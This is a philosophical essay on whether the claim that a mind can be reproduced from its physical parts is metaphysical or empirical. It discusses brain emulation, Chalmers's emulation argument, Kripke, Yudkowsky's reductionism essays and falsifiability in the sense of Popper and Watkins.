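# Is the Claim That a Mind Can Be Reproduced from Its Physical Parts Metaphysical or Empirical?

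## What the claim says and what kinds of claim it could be

The reproduction claim is the thesis that reproducing a brain's physical parts and their interactions fully reproduces the mind. It underlies proposals to copy human brains into computers and supports the view that machines can match human intelligence. People who accept it disagree about what sort of claim it is. Some think reflection alone establishes it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues this way for reductionism, the broader doctrine behind the claim. Others regard it as a prediction with good support from biology and physics. Some critics dismiss it as metaphysics that no test could confirm or refute.

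Part of the trouble is that a single sentence covers two claims of very different strength.

### A duplicate brain and a computer model

On the weak reading, the copy is a physical duplicate, with the same kinds of molecules in the same arrangement. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a teletransporter that builds such a duplicate of a person from new matter. If the weak reading is true, the duplicate has a mind just like the original's.

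On the strong reading, the copy is a computer running a model of the brain. It contains no neurons and shares only a pattern of causes and effects with the brain. If this reading is true, that pattern is enough to reproduce the mind.

The strong reading does not follow from the weak one. A droplet-for-droplet duplicate of a rainstorm would be wet, but a simulated rainstorm, as Chalmers remarks, is not. A simulated computer, however, is a computer. Chalmers calls a property an organizational invariant if any two systems with the same causal organization must share it. Being a computer is an organizational invariant, unlike being wet, and the strong reading is true only if having a mind is one too. Accepting the strong reading while rejecting the weak one is much harder, because a duplicate brain has the original's chemistry as well as its causal organization.

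The question here is whether the copy has the same kind of mind. Neither reading implies that it would be the same person. Chalmers imagines a perfect twin who shares all his qualities but is still somebody else.

The weak reading relies on what philosophers call supervenience. The mental supervenes on the physical if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* illustrates this with watches. Two watches with the same physical makeup keep time equally well, and nobody can change how a watch keeps time without changing its mechanism.

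### Whole brain emulation

The strong reading has a corresponding engineering project, whole brain emulation, which aims to build a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces its behaviour by simulating its internal processes in enough detail. Nobody has emulated a human brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides the work into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model. The builders would need a database of the brain's parts, the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, and enough understanding to know which data matter. They would not have to understand how the brain produces intelligence.

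Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation, and they give a strict version of the distinction. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t. An input I moves the system to its next state by a rule f, and a second rule g turns each state into an output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t)).

Another system, with its own rule F, simulates the original if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state give the same results within a tolerance. It emulates the original if F is also the same as the original's rule f, given a one-to-one matching between the states of the two systems. A giant table of stored answers might simulate a person's conversation without emulating the person's brain. Brains are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, so even a good copy would drift away from its original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the copy behave as the original might have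 under the same noise.

Their criteria of success start with a list of parts and a complete scan. The next levels are a model that shows ordinary brain activity, such as a sleep state, and then a model whose activity resembles one individual's brain more than anyone else's. The highest levels are a model that can fill a human social role, one that has conscious experience, and one that continues the original person's life. They think nothing up to and including the social role depends on strong metaphysical assumptions, and that even physicalism is "convenient but not necessary". Conscious experience in a computer does require a further assumption, multiple realizability, the thesis that different physical states can realise the same mental state. Carboncopies, an organisation concerned with brain emulation, similarly concedes that where the aim includes preserving a subjective sense of self,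 the tests for success depend heavily on assumptions in the philosophy of mind.

### The emulation argument

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) gives the best-known argument from brain emulation to advanced AI. The argument has three premises and a conclusion, in which "AI" means artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.

- (i) "The human brain is a machine." A machine, for Chalmers, is a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact according to laws. Every organ of the body appears to be one, and he sees no reason to except the brain.
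- (ii) "We will have the capacity to emulate this machine (before long)." To emulate the brain is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to replicate its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers derives the premise from two claims: that arbitrarily close simulation of microphysical processes is possible, and that such a simulation can emulate any machine. He also cites the steady growth of knowledge about biological machines.
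- (iii) "If we emulate this machine, there will be AI." By definition the emulation behaves roughly as a human does. The premise adds that anything which behaves in this way is an AI.
- (iv) "Absent defeaters, there will be AI (before long)." This is the conclusion, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "defeaters" covering such things as disasters or a decision to stop.

Chalmers uses "machine" more broadly than "computer". The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers would still count such a brain as a machine, and he points out that engineers might build artificial systems that use the same processes.

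The argument also leaves open whether an emulation would have an inner life, because Chalmers avoids disputes about inner experience by defining intelligence, for the argument's purposes, purely as behaviour and dispositions to behave. The reproduction claim is about minds, so its strong reading could be false even if the emulation argument is sound. Fabiano, in *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, an entry on the AI-safety website Alignment Forum, suggests that the most debated premise is that an emulation could be conscious, or else that human intelligence does not depend on consciousness. Under Chalmers's definition, the argument about AI does not require an emulation to be conscious. Whether human intelligence depends on consciousness still matters in part, because if consciousness affected behaviour in a way that no emulation could reproduce, an emulation would not behave as the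 brain does.

Between them, the emulation argument and the reproduction claim involve five steps, and each could fail for reasons of its own.

| Step | Place in Chalmers's argument | Examined under |
|---|---|---|
| The brain is physical and obeys physical laws | Premise (i) | Whether the brain is only a law-governed physical system |
| A computer can simulate such a system | Premise (ii), the claims about microphysical processes | Whether a physical brain can be simulated by a computer |
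| Some manageable level of detail is enough | Premise (ii), the capacity to emulate | How much detail a copy needs, and what brain models have shown |
| A working copy has a mind | Premise (iii), without the stipulation about behaviour | Whether a working copy would have a mind |
| People will build one in time | "Before long" and "absent defeaters" | What the claim contributes to forecasts of advanced AI |

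Before turning to these steps, we should ask whether reasoning alone could establish the claim as a whole, and which observations could count as evidence for or against it.

### Three distinctions

The question "metaphysical or empirical?" combines three separate questions: how anyone could know whether the claim is true, whether it could have been false, and whether anyone could act on it.

The first is a matter of epistemology. A claim is a priori if someone could know it by reasoning alone, without evidence about the world. It is empirical if observation can raise or lower its probability. In the 1970 lectures that became *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke warned against reading "can be known a priori" as "must be known a priori". Someone may believe that a large number is prime because a computer gave that answer. The belief rests on the laws of physics and the construction of the machine,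 although a mathematician could have reached it by calculation. Likewise, laboratory evidence would still be relevant to people who doubted a sound a priori argument for the reproduction claim.

Whether a claim could have been false is a different question. A truth is necessary if things could not have been otherwise, and contingent if they could. Kripke assigned this notion to metaphysics, "in some (I hope) nonpejorative sense", and distinguished it from the a priori using Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, it is presumably necessarily true, and if false, necessarily false. But nobody has proved or disproved it, so nobody knows a priori whether it is true, and Kripke thought it a further question whether anybody could.

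People can disagree about whether the weak reading is necessary and still make the same predictions. A physicalist who thinks the mind is nothing over and above the working brain holds that a duplicate brain has a mind in every possible world. A dualist may hold instead that consciousness is something further, which laws of nature attach to brains of the right sort. On that view, duplicates have minds in this world but might lack them in a world with other laws. Both expect the duplicate in the teletransporter to be conscious, so no experiment on duplicates would show which of them is right.

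The last distinction is between what is possible in principle and what people can achieve in practice. Sandberg and Bostrom base brain emulation on the physical Church-Turing thesis, the claim that an ordinary computer can simulate every physical process to any desired accuracy. They add that the thesis, even if true, would not show that emulating a brain is feasible. The simulation might need more computing power than anyone will ever have. Slow progress in brain scanning is therefore evidence about when emulation might arrive, but it is very weak evidence about whether a perfect emulation would have a mind.

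### Water and H2O

Kripke's treatment of water is the standard reason to think that a claim about a thing's fundamental nature can be empirical. People first picked out water by its look, feel and perhaps taste, and chemists later discovered that it is H2O. If explorers found a liquid that looked and felt the same but had a different atomic structure, Kripke says it would be "fool's water", on the model of fool's gold. He says the same of imaginary situations. If the lakes in some imagined world held this other liquid, they would not hold water, so that world would not be one in which water had a different composition.

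If that is right, the reasoning has three steps:

1. If water is H2O, then it is necessarily H2O. Reflection on what counts as the same substance supplies this step.
2. Water is H2O. Chemistry supplies this one.
3. So water is necessarily H2O.

The conclusion concerns what water fundamentally is, and nobody could have reached it without observation. Before the chemistry was known, people could coherently imagine experiments showing otherwise. Hilary Putnam, quoted by the philosopher Salmon, said of the idea that water is not H2O, "It is conceivable but it isn't possible!" Soames (2005), in *Kripke on Epistemic and Metaphysical Possibility*, ranks Kripke's discussion among the outstanding achievements of twentieth-century philosophy, though he also tries to free its lessons from certain difficulties. The example assumes that substances fall into kinds independently of human thought. Someone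 who rejects that assumption can accept the chemistry and still deny that water is necessarily H2O.

The reproduction claim might have the same structure. Reflection could establish, for example, that if pain is a certain pattern of neural activity, then nothing with that pattern could lack pain. Investigation would have to show whether pain is that pattern. Kripke doubted that minds fit this structure. Wikipedia's *Naming and Necessity* summarises his argument: the identity of pain with the firing of certain nerve fibres would have to be a necessary truth known from evidence, yet pain without those fibres seems possible. He could explain away the similar impression that water could exist without H2O, since what people imagine is a lookalike. He could not do the same for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. So the water example removes a general obstacle to learning metaphysical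 truths by observation, but the case of the mind still needs its own argument.

"Metaphysical" also has a harsher sense, "impossible to test", in which a claim cannot be both metaphysical and empirical. A critic who uses the word this way needs to support the charge with more than the fact that the claim is about what minds are, because a claim about the fundamental nature of things can be testable. Thales, for example, held that everything is water, and chemistry refuted this.

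### Physicalism, reductionism and functionalism

People who defend the reproduction claim often appeal to three doctrines, and sometimes treat them as one. Physicalism is the view that everything, including minds, is physical or fixed by the physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2015) describes it as usually a metaphysical thesis, parallel to Thales's thesis that everything is water. Reductionism is the view that a whole has no fundamental existence or laws beyond those of its parts and their interactions. Functionalism is the view that a state is mental because of its causal role, whatever it is made of.

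Physicalism does not imply reductionism. Suppose physicists discovered an extra law that operates only when billions of cells form a certain kind of network, and that nobody could derive from the behaviour of smaller assemblies. This law would contradict reductionism, but a physicalist could accept it because the brain would still consist entirely of matter, though some philosophers would refuse to call the law physical. The law would also affect the two readings of the reproduction claim differently. A duplicate brain would have the right network, so the extra law would act on it as it acts on the original. A computer model that included only the laws of the parts would get the brain's behaviour wrong.

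"Non-reductive physicalism" often refers to a milder position. Donald Davidson held that every mental event is a physical event, but that no strict laws connect types of mental event with types of physical event. His view need not conflict with reductionism in the sense used here, because it adds no fundamental laws for wholes.

Reductionism also does not require physicalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* gives the example of Bishop Berkeley, who reduced tables and chairs to collections of ideas and denied that matter exists. The same entry distinguishes reductionist claims based on scientific evidence from those based on a priori principles, so we cannot tell from the label alone how a reductionist means to defend the view.

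Reductionism does not imply functionalism either. Someone may identify pain with a particular electrochemical process in nerve cells and conclude that a silicon system without that process feels no pain. Chalmers describes biological theories of this sort, which hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious. Their defenders can fully accept the weak reading and still reject the strong one.

Finally, functionalism does not require physicalism. If only the causal role matters, a nonphysical substance could fill it as well as neurons do. Chalmers comes close to accepting functionalism without physicalism. He thinks functionalist theories of consciousness are nearer the truth than biological ones, and he expects a good enough computer simulation of a conscious brain to be conscious, but he also says he is sympathetic to some forms of dualism. His functionalism is looser than the definition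 above, because he holds that the right organisation brings consciousness with it in this world, not that consciousness is nothing more than the organisation. He can therefore accept both readings of the reproduction claim without being a physicalist, and an argument against physicalism would not by itself refute either reading.

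## The argument that reductionism is true before any evidence

Yudkowsky made his case in two 2008 essays. In the first, he asks what it means to describe one thing at several levels. In the second, he asks what anyone would observe if reductionism were false. Both are on LessWrong, a website about human reasoning and artificial intelligence, where readers argued with them for years. If his argument works, part of the support for the reproduction claim comes from reflection alone, and no discovery about brains could weaken that part.

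### Levels in the model and levels in the world

In *Reductionism*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls a man who said he had been a Navy gunner. The man claimed that gunners must aim with Newton's mechanics because Einstein's relativity gives the wrong answer for things as slow as artillery shells. Yudkowsky replied that relativity might take too long to compute but would always give the more accurate answer. The man had mistaken a fact about gunners, that they switch to a simpler theory for slow objects, for a fact about shells.

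Yudkowsky treats this as a case of the mind projection fallacy, which is mistaking a feature of one's own thinking for a feature of the world. His larger example is a Boeing 747. Engineers model its flight using airflow and lift, and their program may not represent quarks, the particles found inside protons and neutrons. Physicists who study collisions between gold nuclei use a completely different model. Yet the airliner contains nothing beyond what the physicists study. With enough computing power, someone could model the 747 using only particle fields and fundamental forces. That model would have no entry for "wing", but anyone examining it could work out where the wings were. Yudkowsky expects that it would predict the flight better than the engineers' model.

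Yudkowsky concludes that levels belong to the map (someone's picture of the world) and not to the territory (the world itself), which has only its most basic level. He accepts that the plane has wings but denies that they are something beyond that level, with causal powers of their own. He can therefore agree with Robertson and Wilson's *Levels of Explanation* (2024) that one "why" question can have several correct answers at different levels.

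His two examples are less alike than he suggests. The gunner confused an approximate law with a more exact one, whereas the 747 example is about how a whole relates to its parts. A universe could obey relativity at every speed and still have an extra law for airliners. An essay in The New York Review of Books distinguishes the two issues, calling explanation by constituents "petty reductionism" and noting that Einstein explained Newton's theory of gravitation without it.

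### From levels to incoherence

The second essay appeared that September, and MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Excluding the Supernatural*, later reopened it for discussion. Yudkowsky begins with creationism and asks whether scientists may dismiss an explanation simply because it is supernatural. He takes his definition of the supernatural from Richard Carrier's *Defining Supernatural* (2007), which describes naturalism as the view that every mental thing depends entirely on nonmental things and is entirely caused by them. A supernatural explanation appeals to something mental that cannot be reduced to anything nonmental. A tree spirit would not be supernatural if a microscope showed that she consisted of ordinary particles. On this definition, belief in the supernatural is a special case of denying reductionism.

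Yudkowsky then asks what the universe would look like if reductionism were false. His argument has four steps:

1. Separate levels exist only in people's models of the world.
2. To deny reductionism is therefore to hold that some higher-level thing, such as a 747, has a fundamental existence apart from its quarks.
3. Nobody can say what they would observe in such a universe. Once somebody has specified all the rules, the 747 just joins the list of fundamental things, and the world has one level again.
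4. No experiment can count against a hypothesis that makes no predictions. So if people are entitled to reject non-reductionism, their grounds are that it is incoherent, and observation has nothing to do with it.

He also explains why people still feel able to imagine irreducible minds. Someone who says that water "wants" to run downhill relies on their own brain's machinery for wanting, and the idea seems simple because they can't see that machinery. But if the usual scientific picture is right, their brain is made of quarks, and any prediction they make is one that a system of quarks can produce. People in a reductionist universe could not concretely imagine what the word "non-reductionist" refers to, even though they could say it.

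### The black ball

In July 2009 a LessWrong reader challenged this argument in an open discussion thread. The reader thought reductionism needed the same support from experience as any broad scientific generalisation. Scientists have found that laws about the parts of things explain much of what the things do. They then apply Occam's razor, the rule of preferring theories that assume less, and do not count the whole as a further fundamental entity. After enough successes they expect the next reduction to work too, and when one fails they reasonably blame their own ignorance.

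The reader's example was a "black ball", an image that Yudkowsky had used for explanations that only seem to explain. The reader imagined that somebody found a real one. Scientists can measure and predict its behaviour, but its laws conflict with the rest of physics whenever it interacts with other matter, and every attempt to analyse it into something simpler fails. Nobody could prove that the ball was irreducible, because someone might later find a reduction. The reader still thought that such a ball would be good evidence against reductionism, and that at some point Occam's razor would favour treating it as fundamental.

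Failed analysis alone would be weak evidence against reductionism, since people would fail to analyse many complicated things even if reductionism were true. Most of the evidence in the example comes from the conflict with known laws.

Another participant granted that such an object was technically possible, but thought it so improbable that one could call it impossible before doing any experiment. People sort physical states into classes like "painting of a woman" because the classes help them think, and they revise the classes when it suits them. Physical laws don't change for human convenience, so it would be an astonishing coincidence if a fundamental law followed the boundary of a human concept. The first reader asked how anyone could tell, before looking, which things are human groupings and which are fundamental.

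The coincidence argument is an excellent reason to doubt that there are laws of nature about 747s, a category that aircraft makers invented. It is weaker against a law that applies to any network with more than a certain number of connections, because that condition has nothing to do with human interests. It has almost no force against the black ball, which need not match any concept people already had. And its conclusion is only that something is very improbable, whereas Yudkowsky claimed it was incoherent.

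### A rule for research

Some readers doubted that reductionism was a hypothesis. In a comment under Yudkowsky's first essay, the economist Robin Hanson put the chance that Yudkowsky was wrong below one percent. The commenter Perplexed asked what being wrong would mean, and what observation could raise Hanson's estimate to 80 percent. Perplexed regarded reductionism as a good heuristic for directing research, not as a hypothesis about the world. Another commenter, Jack, said that in practice this means looking at a thing's parts is a good guess when nobody can explain how it behaves.

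If reductionism is only the heuristic "look at the parts first", it cannot support the claim that a mind can be reproduced from its physical parts. A heuristic can be useful, but it is not true or false, and this one guarantees nothing about an object that nobody has finished examining. If looking at the parts keeps working, though, the heuristic view does not explain why. The obvious explanation is that the wholes in question obey the laws of their parts, which is a hypothesis about the world.

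The commenter ata answered Perplexed by describing findings that would cast doubt on reductionism. Physicists might discover that different laws govern the same entities at different levels, or they might need a fundamental law that refers to non-fundamental objects. The gunner's world would be an example, provided that no simpler theory explained why shells departed from relativity. Yudkowsky had similarly told the gunner that if he were right, he could publish the result and collect a Nobel Prize. That reply makes sense only if the gunner's claim has consequences that physicists could check, which is hard to reconcile with step 3.

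### Worlds where reductionism fails

Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument, because people have described non-reductionist worlds in some detail. The commenter kremlin, also writing under Yudkowsky's essay, used Conway's Game of Life, a program that runs on a grid of live or dead cells. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Everything larger on the grid follows from this rule, including the "glider", a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally. According to kremlin, a programmer could make the game non-reductionist by adding instructions that recognise certain large patterns and override the rule for cells. For instance, two gliders might vanish whenever they come within ten cells of each other. Someone who had studied only single gliders would predict a collision, but both gliders would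 disappear first.

In the discussion that MinibearRex reopened, the commenter evand gave the example of The Sims, a computer game about domestic life in which a person, a sofa and a house are each fundamental, with no shared parts or physics. Evand could describe this world from outside but could not imagine living in it, because it is hard to see where a brain would come from. Evand thought it was a mistake to say that the game reduces to the computer running it, since no experiment inside the Game of Life, for example, could reveal what kind of computer was running it. Another commenter replied that a reduction might exist even if nobody inside the world could discover it.

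Whether or not that reply succeeds, these worlds are logically consistent. Computers can run them, and contradictory rules would not determine what happens next.

Yudkowsky's defence is that once somebody has stated the rules, they collapse into a single level. In the modified Game of Life this is easy to do. The original rule looks at nine cells, the cell in question and its eight neighbours, and the new one looks at a larger patch. A programmer could merge them into one rule,

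next state of a cell = F(a large patch of cells around it),

where F gives the usual answer unless the patch contains two gliders that are too close together. The merged rule mentions only cells, so by this standard the modified game counts as reductionist. But then so does any world whose rules somebody can write down. Reductionism in this sense is safe from refutation because it excludes almost nothing. It even allows an extra law that operates only in large networks of brain cells.

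A participant in the 2009 thread stated a stronger doctrine, which does rule out such extra laws for wholes. This is the version that would help someone who wants to build a brain from knowledge of its parts. The participant thought it followed from the universe being a closed system, because a rule that applied only sometimes would need something outside the system to switch it on. The vanishing gliders are a counterexample because the game is closed and its own rules determine when the override applies. So the stronger doctrine is false in some describable worlds, and only observation could show that it is true in this one.

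Step 3 does apply to one version of non-reductionism, which holds that a 747 exists over and above its quarks even though everything happens exactly as it would if the plane were nothing more than its quarks. No observation could support that view or its denial. But a claim that makes no difference to what anyone sees may be pointless without being contradictory.

### Steps that assume reductionism

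Yudkowsky's point about brains assumes that reductionism is true. He argues that if it is true, nobody can concretely imagine a world in which it is false. To support reductionism, he would need to argue in the other direction, from our inability to imagine such a world to the truth of reductionism. That inference is weak, because people in a non-reductionist universe might have limited imaginations too. Yudkowsky openly acknowledges that his argument depends on this assumption. He adds that if a supernatural hypothesis turned out to be true, people would presumably also discover that it was conceivable.

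Even the step from R to I is doubtful. The reader who proposed the black ball pointed out that a painting can have a subject although no quark has one, so a brain made entirely of particles might well represent something that is not made of particles.

Yudkowsky had also claimed that nobody could get evidence for irreducible things, because a reducible brain can produce any prediction that a person makes. Another commenter, Benja Fallenstein, replied with a thought experiment. Suppose physics allowed people to build a hypercomputer, a machine that can do calculations no ordinary computer can, while human brains worked like ordinary computers. No test could prove that the machine was a hypercomputer, since an ordinary program could print any finite list of answers. But people could devise tests whose results would make this much more probable. In *Psychic Powers*, written the next day, Yudkowsky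 accepted the objection.

His own example was telepathy. If beliefs were fundamental, one simple law could connect the beliefs in different minds. If beliefs are arrangements of neurons that receive input through the eyes and ears and act through muscles, there is no reason to expect minds to be connected in any other way. Telepathy is therefore more likely if beliefs are fundamental, and discovering it would be strong evidence, though not proof, that they are. One reader of *Psychic Powers* objected that telepathy might work through unknown physics and be compatible with reductionism. Another replied that this was possible, but that people should still consider irreducible minds more likely than they had before.

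Another commenter did not concede, arguing that no evidence can make a logical impossibility more probable. Yudkowsky's original conclusion depended on that principle. If non-reductionism were incoherent, telepathy could not be evidence for it. Once he agreed that telepathy would be evidence for it, he could claim only that non-reductionism is very improbable.

Yudkowsky already leaned this way in the September essay, which he ends by telling readers to look and see. He says if a god appeared on a mountain, people would see it, and he wants scientists to test religious claims like any others. Carrier, whose definition he uses, also thinks people can understand how a supernatural world would differ from a natural one and could in theory observe the difference.

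### How low a prior can go

The gap between "incoherent" and "very improbable" matters because evidence can close one and not the other. In probability theory,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A contradiction has a probability of zero, and no multiplier changes that. A hypothesis with odds of one to a trillion would reach even odds after four independent findings, each a thousand times more probable if it were true. Starting from Hanson's one percent, a single finding with a ratio of about 100 would be enough.

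There is a good case, based mainly on simplicity, for starting with a low probability that reductionism fails. Yudkowsky ends up describing reductionism as disbelief in fundamentally complicated things. A letter in Physics Today's *Physics, reductionism, and the real world* makes a similar point against Ellis, a critic of complete reductionism. Nobody can check what colour marbles will be in the year one billion, but "marbles are blue" is still a good theory, and adding a date when they change colour only makes it worse. A boundary beyond which reductionism stops working would be the same kind of unsupported addition.

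This is a strong argument, but it depends on somebody having observed some marbles. Yudkowsky's support for a single-level world also depends on what physicists have found. In *Reductive Reference* he says that slow objects seem to follow general relativity even where it changes the answer only at the fourteenth decimal place, and that nobody has observed them following the easier formula instead. In the first essay, too, he says that physics has only one level "as far as we can tell".

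The support for reductionism is indirect for large objects. One reader of *Reductionism* thought Yudkowsky was probably right about the quark model of the 747, but called him overconfident for stating as fact that it would beat the engineers' model, since nobody can build the quark model. A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Reductionism* complained that people can trace an airliner down to its particles but cannot start from the laws of particle physics and arrive at an arrangement that flies. These complaints show that confidence about a 747, or a brain, is an extrapolation from simpler cases, though they are not evidence of an extra law.

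### What would follow for copying a mind

If the argument were sound after all, it would support the weak reading of the reproduction claim, because a duplicate with all the same basic parts in the same arrangement would not lack any further ingredient belonging only to the whole. But the duplicate must include all the basic parts, and reductionism does not specify them. Participants in the 2009 thread imagined "qualions", particles that neurons collect and that give rise to experience. There is no evidence for qualions, but reductionism could still be true in a world that had them, and anyone who copied a brain there without them would leave out the mind.

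Minds also raise a difficulty that airliners do not. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Mitchell Porter asked whether, if higher-level things exist only in minds, the mind of a cognitive scientist exists only in the mind of a cognitive scientist. Another reader answered that the quarks simply are the scientist. A reductionist can say this, just as Yudkowsky says that the quark model contains the wings without a separate entry for them. But it is clear how someone would find the wings from the positions of the particles, and *Angry Atoms* acknowledges that minds are harder. It is easy to picture a hand as a swarm of tiny billiard balls pushing on things, but very hard to see how billiard balls could be angry. The same essay notes that saying atoms make up anger is not enough. Someone has to explain how they do it, which requires ideas about neurons and information processing that reflection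 on maps and territories does not supply.

The argument supports the strong reading even less, since reductionists can disagree about whether having a mind is an organizational invariant. Also, no one could emulate a brain at the level of quarks. According to Yudkowsky, all the computers in the world in 2008 could not have stored a quark model of the 747. Any practical emulation would have to use a simplified map, and how much a map can safely leave out varies from one object to another. The commenter Julian Morrison gave the example of a compact disc. Almost nothing about its atoms matters to its owner, who could use any other disc of the same size and shape with the same pattern of pits. A map of a living thing can safely leave out less. As a commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Reductionism* noted, a description of an organism in terms of its molecules leaves out radioactivity, which can kill it.

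## What observations could count for or against the claim

If reflection does not establish that a mind can be reproduced from its physical parts, defenders of the claim need evidence. Whether evidence could prove or refute the claim depends on how they word it. A single success would prove some versions, but no failure could refute them. Other versions could be refuted by a single failure.

### Claims that something exists

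If somebody built a physical arrangement and showed that it reproduced a particular mind, that would confirm the claim that some arrangement can do so. A hundred failed attempts would not refute the claim, because the right arrangement might still be untried.

The philosopher Karl Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, traces this asymmetry to the form of the sentence. He compares laws of nature to prohibitions. The law of conservation of energy, for example, can take the form "there is no perpetual motion machine", and one working machine would refute it. By contrast, one white raven would prove the sentence "there are white ravens", but nobody can search all of space and time to show that there are none.

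Popper counts a claim as empirical only if some possible observation would contradict it, so he classes bare existence claims as "metaphysical". A claim can be metaphysical in this sense and still be open to proof. Other philosophers of his time used verification as their test, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* lists among his objections that "unicorns exist" would then count as scientific. A critic who applies Popper's label to the reproduction claim shows only that failed attempts cannot refute it, and observations might still support it.

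The claim that a mind can be reproduced from its physical parts is harder to settle than the claim that a white raven exists. Even a complete search of the universe would not refute it, because it is about what an arrangement of parts would do if somebody built it. It is also harder to prove, because people disagree about how to recognise a mind, while anyone can recognise a white raven.

Existence claims are more useful when a theory accompanies them. Popper's example is hafnium, element 72. All attempts to find it failed until the physicist Niels Bohr used his theory to predict several of its properties, which gave chemists something definite to look for. A theory of which features of neurons affect behaviour would similarly help someone building a brain model, while the bare claim that some arrangement would work does not.

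### Claims that mix "all" and "some"

The general version of the claim is "for every mind, some physical arrangement would reproduce it". Watkins, in *Between Analytic and Empirical*, calls sentences of this form "all-and-some" statements. His main example, taken from Carl Hempel, is "every substance is soluble in some solvent". Dissolving one substance does not prove this, because there are always others to try. A substance that has resisted every known solvent does not refute it either, because a chemist may still find one that works. Similarly, reproducing one person's mind would not show that every mind can be reproduced, and failing to reproduce it would not show that it can't be.

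Watkins sorts statements into four forms according to what observation can do to them. The table applies his scheme to the reproduction claim.

| Form | Example | Can observation prove it? | Can observation refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence claim about a limited place and time | "A model in this laboratory reproduces this mouse's behaviour today" | Yes | Yes |
| Universal claim | "Every model built to this specification reproduces the behaviour of the brain it copies" | No | Yes |
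| Unlimited existence claim | "Some physical arrangement would reproduce this mind" | Yes | No |
| All-and-some claim | "For every mind, some physical arrangement would reproduce it" | No | No |

He compares influential all-and-some statements to the claim that a house is haunted. Rustling noises and a moving shape support the claim, but a quiet night does not refute it, since ghosts are often invisible. He nevertheless thinks such statements are true or false and can guide research, because they conflict with testable hypotheses. "Every substance has a solvent" conflicts with "gold is insoluble". Similarly, anyone who thinks a computer model could reproduce every human mind must reject the hypothesis that no computer can behave as a person does.

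Watkins applied the scheme to minds in *Confirmable and Influential Metaphysics* (1958). Banno (2020) quotes the paper's formulation of "psycho-physical correspondence" in a discussion on The Philosophy Forum. Under this formulation, every mental event in an organism has a corresponding physical event that recurs whenever the mental event does. Banno concludes that physicalism is metaphysical by Watkins's standards.

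This doctrine implies that the same mental event always comes with the same physical event, but copying a mind requires the converse, that the same physical events bring the same mental events. Supervenience (no mental difference without a physical one) does imply this. But it is also an all-and-some statement. If two apparently identical brains behaved quite differently, a defender could always say they differed in some physical respect nobody had found yet.

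Defenders can make the claim refutable by listing the physical respects that matter. For example, they could claim that any two brains with the same molecules in the same arrangement have the same kind of mind. This universal claim would be refuted by two such brains that behaved differently by more than noise could explain. Nobody can make such duplicates, but that is a practical obstacle rather than a consequence of the claim's form.

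### Gentile and Ellis

A dispute about reductionism depended on the same difference of form. George Ellis (2005), in *Physics and the Real World*, argued that physics cannot account for such things as emotions, money and football games. He called the idea that everything ultimately reduces to physics an unprovable supposition without predictive power. David Gentile, who wrote the letter to Physics Today about blue marbles, replied that the idea lacked predictive power only because of how Ellis framed it. He said the general hypothesis "reductionism always works" could be refuted but has survived every test so far.

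Ellis replied, also in Physics Today (2006), that Gentile's generalisation was "an untestable conjecture". He argued that reductionism passes its tests only when physicists exclude the real world from them, and that it cannot predict a chess player's next move or what the stock exchange will do tomorrow. He also claimed to have evidence of a boundary at the level of chemistry where molecules assemble into larger structures. From that level upwards, he said, history and context matter as much as physics, and no reductionist account can predict the order of the bases in wheat DNA.

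Gentile is right that a general hypothesis can be testable even if we can't check many of its instances, but his phrase "always works" is ambiguous. If it means that particles obey the same laws inside every object as they do in isolation, one well-documented exception, such as the black ball, would count heavily against it. It could also mean that everything has some explanation in terms of its parts. That is an all-and-some statement, and a reductionist can respond to every failure by saying that nobody has found the explanation yet.

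Ellis is right that reductionism's successes come from systems simple enough to calculate, and that a chess player is not one of them. Anyone confident that reductionism holds for brains is therefore extrapolating a long way. His evidence that it fails above a certain level is much weaker. The wheat example shows that the laws of physics alone are not enough, which no reductionist needs to deny. The laws do not predict where a planet is either, unless somebody supplies its earlier position and motion. There is also a tension in his reply, because if he has evidence that reductionism fails above a certain level, then reductionism is testable there.

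The wheat example is even less of a problem for people who want to copy brains. Biologists learn the order of the bases in wheat DNA by reading it from the plant, not by deriving it from physics. Brain emulation would also start from a scan, which would record the results of a person's history, so nobody would have to predict them. The scan would have to capture everything in the brain's present state that affects what the brain does next, and the builders would still need the right rules for how that state changes.

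### A vague version and a sharp one

Watkins makes untestable statements testable by adding directions for a search. A fruitless search does not refute "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere", because the statement does not specify how to find one. "Everybody has a mother" is testable if it specifies that an umbilical cord once joined mother and child, because an investigator can then trace that connection. In his medical example, a researcher who gives up looking for a cure after years of disappointment has in effect refuted the claim that three years' hard research would find one, but not the claim that a cure exists.

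The reproduction claim becomes testable in the same way once somebody names a level of detail, a criterion of success, a budget and a date. Here is a vague version:

> Some physical arrangement would reproduce this mouse's mind.

And here is a sharp version, with invented figures:

> By the end of 2045, a team spending at most ten billion dollars will scan this mouse's brain and run a computer model of it. The model will represent every neuron and every connection between neurons, but no individual molecules. Before the scan, the team will record the mouse's choices in 100 tasks and keep those records from the people who build the model. The model will match the mouse's choices more closely than any of 20 other mice with the same training does.

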